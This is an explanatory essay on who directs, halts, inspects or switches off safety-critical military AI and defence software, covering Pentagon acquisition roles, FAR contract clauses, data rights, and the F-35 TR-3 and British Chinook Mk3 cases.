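# Civilian developers and military authority in safety-critical AI projects: who controls the work and who can stop it

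## Who does what in a military software project

Armed forces rely on civilians to write and test much of the software in their aircraft, weapons and command systems. Some are government employees, and others work for contractors. Much of what they produce is safety-critical, meaning that its failure or misuse can cause death, serious injury or major damage. The military authority (the officers who direct a project or use its product, and the civilian officials above them) controls this software. The technical staff (the engineers, scientists and testers who build or assess a system) usually want the same thing as the military authority, but sometimes they conclude that a system should wait or stop while the military authority wants it in service. The outcome then depends on contracts, reporting lines and approval rules.

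Most of the published law and evidence on the subject comes from the United States and Britain. The most important American institution is the Department of Defense, usually called the Pentagon. It has also used the name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025.

### From request to use

An American project might build an AI model that watches drone video and marks possible military targets. The Pentagon already has a similar tool in Maven Smart System, a software platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. The user can then compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach, choose one and order the strike without leaving the program. Human analysts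 remain responsible for checking the labels. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, so a wrong label that a tired analyst misses is a serious matter.

The imaginary project begins in a combatant command, one of the headquarters that run US military operations. Its analysts cannot watch all the video its drones collect, and its commander wants help. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) sets the basic rules for what follows. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this procedure the preferred one for all Pentagon software in March 2025. Future users draft a short statement of what they need, and a sponsor, who speaks for them, approves it before full development starts. In this project, the command is its own sponsor, so it can define what the software is for and revise that later,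 but it cannot give an engineer an order. The commander answers to the secretary of defense, who answers to the president.

A senior official, the decision authority, then picks a programme manager, who is responsible for the project's cost, schedule and performance. The programme manager may be an officer or a civilian. He or she plans how to buy, test and support the software, directs the programme office's staff, and signs an agreement with the sponsor on what each will contribute. DAU's *Software Acquisition*, guidance from the Pentagon's school for its buyers, places this agreement before full development. Under the 2020 rules, the programme must show that the software is viable for operational use within a year of first committing money to its development, and must deliver new capabilities at least once a year after that.

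The programme manager reports to a portfolio acquisition executive (PAE), who runs a group of related programmes. Hegseth announced the post in November 2025, and Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, quotes him as saying that authority "will run directly from the program manager to the PAE". Congress then wrote the same reporting line into section 1802 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Portfolio executives report to the acquisition chief of their service, who reports to the acquisition chief of the whole Pentagon. *From DAS to WAS* (2025), by the law firm Covington, lists their broad powers, which include making decisions on cost, schedule and performance "with speed as the priority", and creating councils that can trade away requirements and waive any technical standard that is not in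 statute. The same reform gave the Pentagon 150 days to rewrite its acquisition instructions, including the 2020 software rules, so the detailed procedures are still changing.

Only a contracting officer can sign, change or end a contract. The FAR's *1.602-1 Authority* (2026), part of the rulebook for US government purchasing, limits that officer to the authority that a superior has delegated in writing. Covington reports that the portfolio executive now supervises contracting officers.

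The prime contractor holds the contract with the government. It must deliver what the contract promises, and it directs its own employees. For Maven this is Palantir, a data-analysis company that won a five-year, $480 million contract for the system in May 2024, according to the trade publication DefenseScoop. In the imaginary project, a subcontractor supplies the AI model to the prime. For that work it answers to the prime, which passes on the Pentagon's requests. Anthropic, an AI developer, has supplied Maven's language models through Palantir's software in much this way. Anthropic also had its own contract with the Pentagon from July 2025, according to CSIS, so a company can be a subcontractor and a direct contractor at the same time.

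Government engineers check what the companies deliver. Some work in the programme office and answer to its manager. Others belong to a technical authority, an office that rules on technical standards and, in the traditional arrangement, does not answer to the programme manager. Testing is also split between the programme, which runs its own tests, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Under Title 10 of the US Code (in the copy at FedLexGraph's *Office of the Secretary of Defense*), the director reports directly to the secretary of defense and the deputy secretary. For programmes on the director's oversight list, the director's office approves the plans for operational tests and judges whether the results show that the software is effective, suitable and survivable.

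An authorizing official must also approve the software for use on military networks, and this official need not belong to the programme office. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered a reorganization of Maven. According to DefenseScoop, it put the programme office in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, the authorizing official under the under secretary for research and engineering, and the contracts under an existing Army agreement. A Palantir engineer worried about Maven would therefore find no single government office in charge of everything.

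The finished model goes back to the commander who asked for it. The commander can order the headquarters staff to use it, to use it only for certain tasks, or to leave it switched off. But to get the model itself changed, the commander has to go back to the programme manager. The programme manager may need the contracting officer, who deals with the prime contractor, which deals with the subcontractor.

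### Government engineers and company engineers

An engineer employed by the government, whether civilian or in uniform, is inside the chain of command, which runs up through supervisors to the secretary and the president. Someone in that chain can tell the engineer to continue, assign them to other work, or overrule their advice.

The November 2025 reform gives programme leaders more control over technical staff. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published with it, promises portfolio executives "direct supervisory authority" over people in contracting, testing and systems engineering. It also makes technical experts accountable to programme leaders and expects them to help reduce the amount of testing. The Pentagon says that, in some cases, too many holders of technical authority with too little expertise had delayed programmes and driven costs over budget. That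 may well be true, and safety remains among the strategy's aims. Still, an engineer who wants to wait will increasingly have to persuade a boss whose own success depends on speed. The Pentagon also plans to seek money for bonuses for programme managers who take risks that succeed.

Company engineers are outside the chain of command, so a general cannot order a Palantir programmer to fix a fault. The Pentagon can hold Palantir to its contract, and Palantir can instruct the programmer. Company staff have a kind of leverage that government staff lack, because their employer can decide to stop selling. Google was an early partner in Project Maven, the programme that later produced Maven Smart System, but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. The project continued without Google, and CSIS recounts that Palantir took its place shortly afterwards.

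Working on the project as an engineer does not give anyone in either group the power to halt it. A few posts include the right to withhold a signature, and that right passes to whoever holds the post.

### What civilian control means

"Civilian control of the military" means control by elected leaders and the people they appoint. A civilian engineer who writes targeting software has no share in it beyond a citizen's vote. A standard American statement of the idea is *To Support and Defend* (2022), an open letter published in War on the Rocks by eight former secretaries of defense and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the letter, control of operational orders runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders. Congress shares in control through money, legislation and oversight, and the courts through their power to find an order illegal.

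A dispute between engineers and the Pentagon is often between two groups of civilians, the officials who hold public office and the engineers who know the system from working on it. The secretary and the under secretaries are civilians, and a portfolio executive may be one too. When the U.S. Navy named its first three portfolio executives, on an interim basis, it chose a vice admiral for aviation and two civilians for mission systems and munitions.

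The argument for giving office-holders control starts with the use of force. Killing on behalf of a country is about the gravest thing a government does, and voters can remove a president who does it badly but not a company's chief engineer. The War on the Rocks letter says that elected and appointed civilians have "the right to be wrong", meaning they may insist on a mistaken policy even after being warned against it. Officers must carry out lawful orders even when they doubt the orders are wise. If a four-star general has no veto, it is hard to see why a contractor's software team should have one. The technical staff may also know only part of the situation. A tool that makes errors may still make fewer than the exhausted analysts it replaces, and delaying it can also harm people.

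That argument has limits. The letter is about soldiers, who have sworn an oath, and does not cover companies, which are ordinarily free to decide what they sell. Under the letter, officials are also expected to give doubters ample opportunity to speak. The right to be wrong is easier to defend when officials have heard a warning than when they are wrong because nobody who understood the problem was present.

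The engineers' argument begins with the point that someone has to know how a system fails before anyone can decide whether the failures are tolerable. With AI, this knowledge is hard to write down and hand over. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) explains why. An AI model's behaviour can vary with its inputs and surroundings, so nobody can test it exhaustively. Its performance can also decline as conditions diverge from its training data, so a test report may be a poor guide to how the system performs months later. People can only partly interpret how the model reaches an answer.

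Lugo and Davis, both at Purdue University, also took an imaginary AI programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's software procedure, alongside an ordinary software programme, and checked what guidance officials would find at each step. The procedure covered modular development and general cybersecurity well, but it offered weak guidance or none on handling training data, tracing a model's history, when to retrain and what to do as performance declines. Supplementary documents filled some of these gaps, but programme offices had to work out how to apply them. Lugo and Davis examined documents rather than real projects, and they do not argue that engineers should have a veto. Their findings do suggest that where guidance is weak, whoever understands the model has to catch dangerous faults, and that person can do little about them if no one has to listen. This is a reason to give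 someone with technical knowledge and no deadline to meet the power to stop an unsafe system.

### Three decisions

These two arguments conflict less often than they seem to, because "stopping the project" can mean several things. Suppose the testers find that the hypothetical model often mislabels ambulances on snowy roads as military trucks.

One decision is whether to continue development. The officials who run the programme make this decision based on money and priorities, and Congress provides the funding. Portfolio executives now have "broad termination authority", according to AIAA's *Ensuring Readiness Through Acquisition & Sustainment Reform*, an aerospace institute's summary of the 2026 defence act. The trouble with ambulances is a weak reason to cancel a programme, because more pictures of snow might fix the problem.

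Whether the model is safe enough to field is a separate decision. It depends on how often the model errs, in what conditions, and how likely an analyst is to notice. The technical staff know these things best, but someone else may make the decision. Military organisations have a procedure called risk acceptance, in which a named official signs off on operating a system despite a known hazard. That official might approve the model for use in the desert but not in the Arctic.

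A commander could limit what the model is used for, for example by allowing it to count vehicles in a depot but not to propose targets. Law and orders from above set the outer limits, and a company may add more through a usage policy, contract terms that say what a customer may not do with a model. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over such terms. CSIS reports that the Pentagon wanted a right to "any lawful use" of Anthropic's model, Claude, and that the company would not give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Claude was already in use inside Maven at the time.

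Elected leaders have the strongest claim to decide how a system is used, and engineers have the strongest claim to judge whether it is safe. In a real dispute, the two questions can be hard to separate. A company might ban the use of its model in autonomous weapons because it thinks machines should never decide to kill, a moral position that voters and their representatives can fairly contest. It might also ban that use because its engineers believe the model makes too many mistakes, and an election cannot settle whether they are right.

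## How a contract decides who can give orders and stop work

The Pentagon can direct a company through its contract, although a general has no authority over the company's programmers. A company that signs a standard defence contract agrees that the Pentagon may change, suspend or end the work, and that the company will keep working while it disputes any of these decisions. These terms come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and give the contracting officer several powers that the company does not have.

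The FAR is being rewritten. In 2025, agencies began using shorter replacement text under deviations, which are temporary departures from the official code. On June 23, 2026, the FAR Council, which maintains the rulebook, published four proposals that start to make the changes permanent, according to Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026), a consultancy's summary. The clause numbers below are those of the official code. In the replacement text that the Department of Energy (2025) posted, the rule on continuing work during a dispute has a new number, 33.205-7, and is titled "Obligation to continue performance". A contract signed during the changeover may contain either wording, so the parties to a dispute need to check which one theirs uses.

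### What the company agrees to

The changes clause (52.243-1 in a fixed-price contract for goods) lets the contracting officer change the specifications of goods the company is making specially for the government. The officer does this by written order and does not need the company's consent. If the new work costs more or takes longer, the company can ask for more money or time, normally within 30 days. If the two sides cannot agree on the amount, the company does the work anyway and disputes the payment later.

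The order must stay within the general scope of the contract. A contracting officer could tell the supplier of the imaginary drone-video model to make it recognise smaller vehicles, but could not use the clause to turn it into a missile guidance system. The order must also come from someone with the authority to change the contract. A colonel who asks the engineers for a new feature during a meeting has not changed the contract, and the company may never be paid for building it.

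When the Pentagon buys a commercial product already on sale to the public, the standard terms (FAR clause 52.212-4) allow changes only if both sides agree in writing. An AI developer selling its ordinary model on those terms can therefore refuse a modification, although the government can still end the contract.

A stop-work order suspends work without ending the contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order*, the contracting officer may halt all or part of the work for 90 days, or longer if the company agrees. The company must comply immediately and keep its costs down during the stoppage, as stated in the copy of the clause from a government laboratory's contract in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *General Lab Information*. Before the order expires, the officer must cancel it, extend it with the company's agreement, or terminate the contract, according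 to the regulation's *Subpart 42.13*.

Stopping work costs the government money. If work resumes, the company can claim for the delay and the added expense. Under the FAR's payment terms, the government must allow the reasonable costs of the stoppage even if it later ends the contract because the company defaulted. An official senior to the contracting officer must approve a stop-work order before it is issued. The company's engineers can ask for an order but cannot issue one. The order covers only the company's work, so analysts in a headquarters where an earlier version of the model is already running can keep using it.

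The government can also end the contract without alleging any fault by the company. This is called termination for convenience (clause 52.249-2 in most large fixed-price contracts), and the contracting officer need only decide that it is in the government's interest. The company recovers its costs so far and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. The company cannot end the contract just because the project no longer suits it.

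Under the FAR's disputes clause, 52.233-1, the company must "proceed diligently with performance" and comply with any decision of the contracting officer while any claim or appeal is pending. A company that disagrees submits a claim to the contracting officer, who rules on it. The company can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. A case can take years, and Jones (2025), who teaches contract management at the Pentagon's school for its buyers, describes the duty to keep working as covering the entire disputes process.

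The basic clause covers disputes "arising under" the contract, which are those that another of its clauses can settle, such as how much to pay for a change. A stricter version adds disputes "relating to" the contract, including accusations that the government has broken it. Suppose the Pentagon promised the model's developer a set of test videos and never sent them. The developer might argue under the basic clause that this breach frees it to stop work, but that argument is much harder to make under the stricter version. The Code of Federal Regulations (*48 C.F.R. § 233.215*, November 2024 text) requires the stricter version for aircraft, missiles, warships and related electronic systems, and whenever the contracting officer finds that continued work is vital to national security.

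The government has a good reason to require companies to keep working during a dispute. Without that duty, a shipyard could stop work on a half-built submarine until the Navy gave in over the price. But the clause has no separate rule for safety, so a company that thinks its product may kill the wrong people has the same duty to keep working as one that thinks it is owed another $2 million.

The contract does not oblige anyone to deliver a product that fails its specification, but it leaves a gap when a product meets every written requirement and is still dangerous.

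### Subcontractors and the government

A subcontractor's contract is with the prime contractor or a higher subcontractor, not with the government, and American law generally lets a company enforce a contract only against the party that signed it. The Contract Disputes Act, the statute behind the disputes clause, gives a "contractor" the right to bring a claim and defines the term as a party to a government contract. In *United States v. Johnson Controls* (1983), a federal appeals court applied this rule and held that a subcontractor could not appeal directly.

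A subcontractor that can't claim against the government directly usually relies on the prime contractor to bring the claim in its own name and pass on any money it wins. The prime has to agree, and it may prefer to stay on good terms with the government, its customer. It must also be liable to the subcontractor for the loss, or the government can have the claim dismissed.

Orders pass more easily from the government down to subcontractors. Prime contractors usually copy the government's clauses into their subcontracts, a practice called flow-down, so that they can suspend or end a subcontractor's work whenever the government suspends or ends theirs. Under Subpart 42.13, contracting officers should include guidance on subcontracts in a stop-work order. A subcontractor can therefore be bound by the decision of an official it has no right to petition.

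Safety depends most on how information moves. The subcontractor's engineers may be the only people who understand a fault, yet their official account of it reaches the Pentagon through the prime contractor, which will lose money if the project is late. A careful prime contractor will pass the warning on quickly, but a less careful one may soften it or hold it back until somebody has a fix.

### Other transaction agreements

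Under section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code, the Pentagon can pay for prototypes through an "other transaction" instead of a FAR contract. An other transaction is a legal agreement that is neither a procurement contract nor a grant. Congress created these agreements partly to attract companies that found ordinary defence contracting too slow or too intrusive. A project generally qualifies only if a small business or a company outside the traditional defence industry does significant work on it, or if private money covers at least a third of the cost.

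Other transactions are now common for AI. Hegseth's March 2025 order made them a default way to buy under the Pentagon's software procedure. According to Anthropic's announcement, its direct agreement of July 2025 was a two-year prototype other transaction with a $200 million ceiling. OpenAI had received one of the same size a month earlier.

None of the clauses above applies automatically to an other transaction. The parties decide who may change the work, whether the company can suspend it, how they will settle disputes and whether work continues during them. They could agree, for example, that either side's chief engineer may pause testing for ten days after finding a hazard, with no penalty for the delay. They could also include a usage policy. If the Pentagon badly wants a company's model and the company does not need the Pentagon's money, the company could get terms that a traditional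 contractor would not bother to ask for.

But a company that is free to negotiate a right may not get it. The government's negotiators can start from the familiar FAR clauses, and a small company hoping for a large production order may not push back. Many of these agreements also run through a consortium, in which a managing organisation signs with the government and then signs separate agreements with its members, so a member has the same problem as a subcontractor.

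The protection can also end when it would matter most, as the system moves from prototype to production. If the original award was competitive and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may give the same company a production deal without a new competition, using either a second other transaction or an ordinary FAR contract. A developer that won the right to pause a trial with 20 analysts could lose that right when the system expands to 20,000, unless it negotiates for it again.

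### Two weeks before delivery

In the imaginary case of the drone-video model, the prime contractor has an ordinary fixed-price FAR contract and has copied its standard clauses into its agreement with the model's developer. The developer will receive $8 million on delivery and has spent $6 million so far. Two weeks before the delivery date, its engineers discover that the model mistakes ambulances in snow for military trucks.

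The engineers tell their own managers first. The managers can halt other work, assign everyone to fixing the fault and refuse to release the current version. This has few consequences so far, because the delivery date has not passed. If the team can fix the problem in ten days, the matter may end there.

Suppose the fix needs two months because the company has to collect and label new pictures. The developer writes to the prime contractor, and would be wise to include the test results and a plain statement that the model could cause an attack on an ambulance. The engineers may also know government testers from joint meetings, and phoning them might get attention faster. Those testers can alert the programme manager, but they cannot change the delivery date. Whistleblower law protects some reports that bypass the company.

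The prime contractor can suspend the developer's work under the stop-work clause in their subcontract, or give the developer more time. But it still owes the government a working system on the original date, so it will probably ask the contracting officer for an extension. The contracting officer will consult the programme manager, who may have promised the commander that the tool would be ready before winter.

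Whether the government can reject the model depends on the specification. If it requires the model to identify ambulances correctly in snow, the model fails, and the government can reject it. A company that knows about the failure, hides it and bills the government anyway risks a case under the False Claims Act, which can triple the damages. That risk gives the engineers a strong argument inside their own firm. But if the specification requires 95% accuracy on an agreed set of test videos, very few of which show snow, and the model scores 96%, then the model meets the contract and the company has promised to deliver it.

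The government still decides whether to wait for the model or take it on time. It can agree on a later date, perhaps in exchange for a lower price. It can issue a stop-work order while officials decide, or use the changes clause to add a snow requirement and pay for the extra work. It could also take the model on time and tell users to keep it switched off in winter.

If the prime wants the model on the original date and the developer refuses to hand it over, the prime can terminate the subcontract for default. The standard default clause excuses failures caused by events beyond the developer's control, such as floods and strikes, but a weakness in the developer's own model is unlikely to count. If a replacement costs $11 million, the developer owes the $3 million difference from the original price. It also loses the $6 million it has already spent, so refusing costs it $9 million before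 lawyers' fees, and the prime may claim for other losses. If the government had instead cancelled the work for convenience and the prime had passed the settlement down, the developer would have recovered its $6 million and a small profit.

The developer can sue the prime and argue that it was right to refuse. If the court finds the termination wrongful, it will usually treat it as a termination for convenience. But the developer has to stay in business without the money until then, and a prime may choose its next supplier before the court rules.

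These clauses make it expensive to refuse to finish a model, but they don't physically force anyone to finish it. Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act are a separate matter. A wealthy AI company could decide that keeping a dangerous tool out of service is worth $9 million, but a start-up with one customer could not afford to. Engineers can gain some control most easily months earlier, when the parties are writing the specification and can still add ambulances and snow to the test.

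### What a warning is worth in court

A written warning can also protect the company if someone dies. In the leading case, a Marine Corps CH-53D helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise on April 27, 1983. LexPlug's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp*, a summary for law students, says the co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure would hold it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

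Members of the armed forces generally cannot sue the US government for injuries connected with their service, which makes the manufacturer the obvious target. But if juries could punish a manufacturer for a design the military had chosen, they would in effect be overruling the military, and companies would pass the cost on in their prices. In 1988, the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect in some cases. Under the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp*, the company must show that

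- the government approved reasonably precise specifications for the equipment,
- the equipment conformed to them, and
- the company warned the government about any dangers in using the equipment that the company knew of and the government did not.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has since applied the same test.

The duty to warn exists because companies would otherwise have a reason to hide dangers. Reporting one might lose them the contract, while staying quiet would leave them with both the contract and the defence. The duty means that a company keeps the defence only if it discloses the dangers it knows about. So the imaginary developer's lawyers have a selfish reason to want the engineers' findings in front of a government official, in writing, before delivery. An email that reaches only the prime contractor may not be enough.

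Once the company has given the warning, though, it has protected its legal interest. The government can read about the ambulances, decide it needs the model anyway and order delivery. A company that then complies will be in a stronger position in court than one that never mentioned the problem. *Boyle* doesn't give the company a right to delay delivery or protect it from termination for default. It also requires the company to warn only of dangers it actually knows about, so it does little to encourage a firm to look for others.

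The other conditions are harder to apply to AI. Officials can approve a drawing of a hatch, and a court can see what they approved. With a trained model, they may have approved only a target score on a test, while the behaviour that killed someone came from training data that no official had examined. A company could argue that the score was a precise specification. The victim's lawyers would answer that the government never considered the weakness, let alone chose it. If courts accept that answer, AI developers will have less protection than helicopter makers and more reason to involve the government in the details of design and testing.

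### When the customer refuses delivery

The customer can also stop a project by refusing the product. The Pentagon did this with the F-35, its most expensive aircraft programme, and the case shows how hard such a halt is to sustain.

The trouble came from Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion upgrade to the jet's computers, displays and software. The most detailed public account is *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Test pilots found that the software did not start reliably. It was also unstable in flight, with faults in the radar and cockpit displays. An earlier design problem with the main processor had made matters worse, because the supplier delivered too few processors, late and with defects.

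The US services would not accept new F-35s without working TR-3 equipment. Deliveries stopped in July 2023 and resumed in July 2024, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026). Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, kept building jets during the halt and parking them, and the number in storage reportedly reached as many as 110. In March 2024, while undelivered jets were still accumulating, the Pentagon's acquisition chief approved full-rate production, according to the test office's report for that year.

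The halt ended because the military accepted a lower standard. The programme made a cut-down version of the software by switching off some combat functions that older F-35s already had, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, the DOT&E test office's report on fiscal 2025. The services, the programme office and Lockheed then agreed that the military would accept jets with this version and use them for training. Programme officials told the GAO that having more than 100 aircraft parked at contractor sites had become too risky. General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, warned, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over" (Losey, 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*).

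The Pentagon held back about $5 million for each jet it accepted in this condition, and agreed to release parts of it as Lockheed met conditions such as proving that the weapons worked. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 of these jets, including all those that had been in long-term parking because of TR-3. If it withheld the full amount on each, the total would be about $870 million.

Lockheed's contract also offered bonuses for on-time delivery, and officials could see that the company would miss almost all of them. The GAO found that the programme changed the contract so that Lockheed could earn some of this money for other things. More than $100 million went towards better software laboratories, and more than $100 million towards repairs, hardware and test equipment. The GAO concluded that this gave the contractor a second chance at fees it would otherwise have lost, though there is a case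 for paying to fix the cause of a delay. It also concluded that the programme's bonuses had largely failed to hold contractors to their delivery dates, and recommended that the Pentagon rethink them and check how many aircraft Lockheed can deliver on time.

The test office reported that by the end of September 2025, a year after deliveries resumed, the US services had still received no combat-capable TR-3 jets. It counted 158 aircraft delivered with TR-3, fewer than the GAO's earlier total, possibly because the GAO included jets for other countries. Lockheed expected to start delivering combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late.

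It is difficult to check whether it has. The GAO finished its next report on F-35 production and modernisation on June 25, 2026, but the Pentagon ruled that it contained controlled information and blocked its release. This was the first time that had happened in more than 20 years of these reviews (South China Morning Post, *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20 years*, 2026). The defence committees in Congress did receive the report. The F-35 programme office told the Swiss broadcaster RTS that publishing so much performance and readiness data in one place would create security risks (Swissinfo, *Pentagon ‘blocked’ critical F-35 fighter jet report*). Britain also flies the F-35, and its defence ministry had not seen the report by September (Allison, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, 2026).

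The GAO published a separate audit of the fleet's upkeep on June 11, 2026. *F-35 Sustainment* reports that the share of time F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. Most of that fall is unrelated to TR-3, since the fleet has had problems with parts and maintenance for years. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, Air Force officials told the auditors that new jets with unfinished software partly caused the 2025 decline in the share able to perform every mission.

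The Pentagon had far more power over Lockheed than any subcontractor's engineers would have over the Pentagon. It could refuse the aircraft and withhold some of the payment, yet after a year it accepted them unfinished. Lockheed is its only supplier of F-35s, and it plans to keep buying them. *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the two agreed in October 2026 on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more, which Congress must still approve and fund.

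## Who can inspect, change or switch off the software after delivery

The Pentagon can run software it has accepted, but it may be unable to find out why the software misbehaves or to repair it. Programmers write software as source code, which a trained person can read and edit, and then convert it into machine instructions that are very hard to follow. A customer with only the machine instructions has to ask the supplier to fix any fault. If the software runs inside a classified network, the supplier may never hear that there is a fault.

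### What data rights allow

Data rights are the government's legal rights to use, inspect, change and share software and technical data it has paid for. When a company writes software specifically for the Pentagon, these rights depend mainly on who paid for the development. *Government rights*, a section of the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, sets out three standard licences. Software a company already sells to the public usually comes with the company's own licence instead.

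| Licence | When it applies | What government engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use, change and copy the software, and give it to anyone, including the supplier's competitors |
| Government purpose rights | The government and the company both paid | The same, but only for government purposes; after a period, normally five years, the rights become unlimited |
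| Restricted rights | The company paid for all the development | Run the software and modify their own copy, but share it with outsiders only in narrow cases |
| Commercial licence | The company sells the software to the public | Whatever the company's licence allows |

The five years start when the parties sign the contract that requires the development, so part of the period may have passed before delivery. Under the 2002 wording of restricted rights in the Code of Federal Regulations, the government can use a program on only one computer at a time. Technical data, such as the drawings of a part, has a similar category called limited rights, under which the government can use privately developed data itself but generally can't give it to another manufacturer.

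These categories help determine who can repair a fault. If the Pentagon had paid for the whole drone-video model and the developer went bankrupt, government engineers could work on it themselves or hire a competitor. If the developer had paid for it, the engineers could try to modify the government's copy but would struggle to bring in outside help. The two sides can negotiate a special licence, but the company does not have to grant more than the standard rights, and the contracting officer does not have to accept less.

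A right to change software is also of little use without the source code. Data rights only give permission, so the contract must separately require the company to deliver the code. Otherwise, the government could hold unlimited rights in a program without having the source code for its engineers to read.

AI developers mostly sell commercial software. The Pentagon's clause *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025) counts software as commercial if a company has sold it or offered it to the public, or will be selling it in time for delivery. A version adapted for the government can still qualify if the changes are minor. Agencies normally accept the vendor's customary licence unless it conflicts with federal law or does not meet their needs, according to SamSearch's *Commercial computer software*, a summary of the general federal rule. Such licences seldom include source code,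 because the company paid to develop the product and would soon lose its advantage if it gave every customer the code. An agency that needs more access has to negotiate for it, preferably before signing the contract.

### Britain's grounded Chinooks

In 1995 Britain's Ministry of Defence ordered 14 Chinook transport helicopters from Boeing. Six were a standard version and flew satisfactorily from the start. The other eight, the Chinook Mark 3, had modifications for special forces. Boeing delivered them in December 2001, and the ministry put them into storage.

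*Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, explained why. The helicopters met the contract, but the ministry lacked evidence that the software running their cockpit electronics met British defence standards. The contract had not required anyone to analyse the software to those standards. It also left out other features that the ministry had classed as essential. Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004) reported that they could fly only in clear weather. It quoted Edward Leigh, chair of the Public Accounts Committee of MPs, calling the deal "one of the most incompetent procurements of all time".

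Engineers who can read source code can check how software would behave in conditions that never arose in test flights. The ministry had not secured access to the code. In the UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), Leigh said that the ministry had chosen cheaper, modified cockpit electronics and then could not show that they were safe. The trade publication Army Technology reported that the ministry denied trying to save money, and that Boeing had refused to hand over the code because it was the company's intellectual property. The official findings, however, blame the contract for the lack of access.

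The helicopters stayed on the ground because nobody could show that the software was safe, even though it had not been shown to be dangerous. Requiring a demonstration of safety is sensible for an aircraft, but the ministry took years to find a way to meet that requirement.

In 2004 the auditors expected repairs to add about £127 million to the original £259 million and to bring the helicopters into service in mid-2007. The ministry considered twelve options and that June chose a project called Fix to Field, which would have made the Mark 3s both airworthy and fit for special operations. The first priced proposal was unaffordable, and talks over a cheaper one dragged on. By 2007 British forces in Afghanistan urgently needed more helicopters. In March the ministry dropped Fix to Field and decided to convert the eight Chinooks to roughly the standard of its existing fleet, giving up their special-forces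 role for the time being.

The ministry made this decision quickly and without the detailed analysis usual for such a large investment, according to the National Audit Office's *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* (June 2008). It had not asked Boeing what the conversion would cost, and the estimate later rose by 70%. The ministry replied that it had used plenty of existing analysis, and that approaching Boeing would have put Fix to Field at risk before the decision to cancel it. The auditors thought that Fix to Field, though it would have cost £85 million more, had been "well planned, technically mature, and affordable", as FlightGlobal reported. The eight helicopters cost at least £422 million in total, or more than £50 million each. The first converted helicopter had completed a test flight by July 2009.

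Keeping the helicopters in storage protected their crews from software that nobody could confirm was safe, but it created other risks. The committee found that troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters and made more dangerous journeys by road. The ministry fitted older Chinooks with extra equipment for night missions, which made the aircraft harder to fly.

HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2009) contain the ministry's reply to the committee, which had called it "irresponsible" to buy modern defence equipment without specifying access to the software. The ministry promised not to sign contracts until it had arranged access to essential source code or found another way to establish that the software was safe. It would also count a refusal of access against a bidder. The committee had also asked it to consider other countries' safety records with similar software. The ministry said it now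 did so, but only where the foreign authority had shown its competence, and it would still check for differences in how Britain used the aircraft.

Sharing information can still be a problem on newer helicopters. In an October 2025 answer, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, linked a certification risk on Britain's next Chinooks to whether information is shared on time (Parallel Parliament, *Chinook Helicopters*, 2025).

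### Hosted and deployed models

An AI developer can run a model on its computers and let the customer use it over a network (a hosted model), or supply a copy that runs on the customer's systems (a deployed model). Cloud companies often provide the computers in either case, so the contract has to specify who controls what.

A hosted model's developer receives every prompt (the text, images or other material that a user gives the model). The developer can read and keep these prompts, although the contract may forbid it. It can also change the model overnight or cut off a customer. If the drone-video model were hosted, and the developer's engineers learned one morning that it mistook ambulances for military trucks, they could switch it off by lunchtime. They could also switch it off by mistake while soldiers were relying on it, and the company's managers could threaten to switch it off during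 an argument over money.

Once a model is deployed, the customer holds most of the powers to inspect, change or switch it off. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one deployed model, Claude Gov. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, the versions of Claude for national security users, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin issued the order on August 27 in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

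Anthropic's part in putting the model on Pentagon systems ends when it supplies the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. After that, it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The deployed copy doesn't change with use. To change how it behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it.

The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real work, then compare its behaviour with established baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

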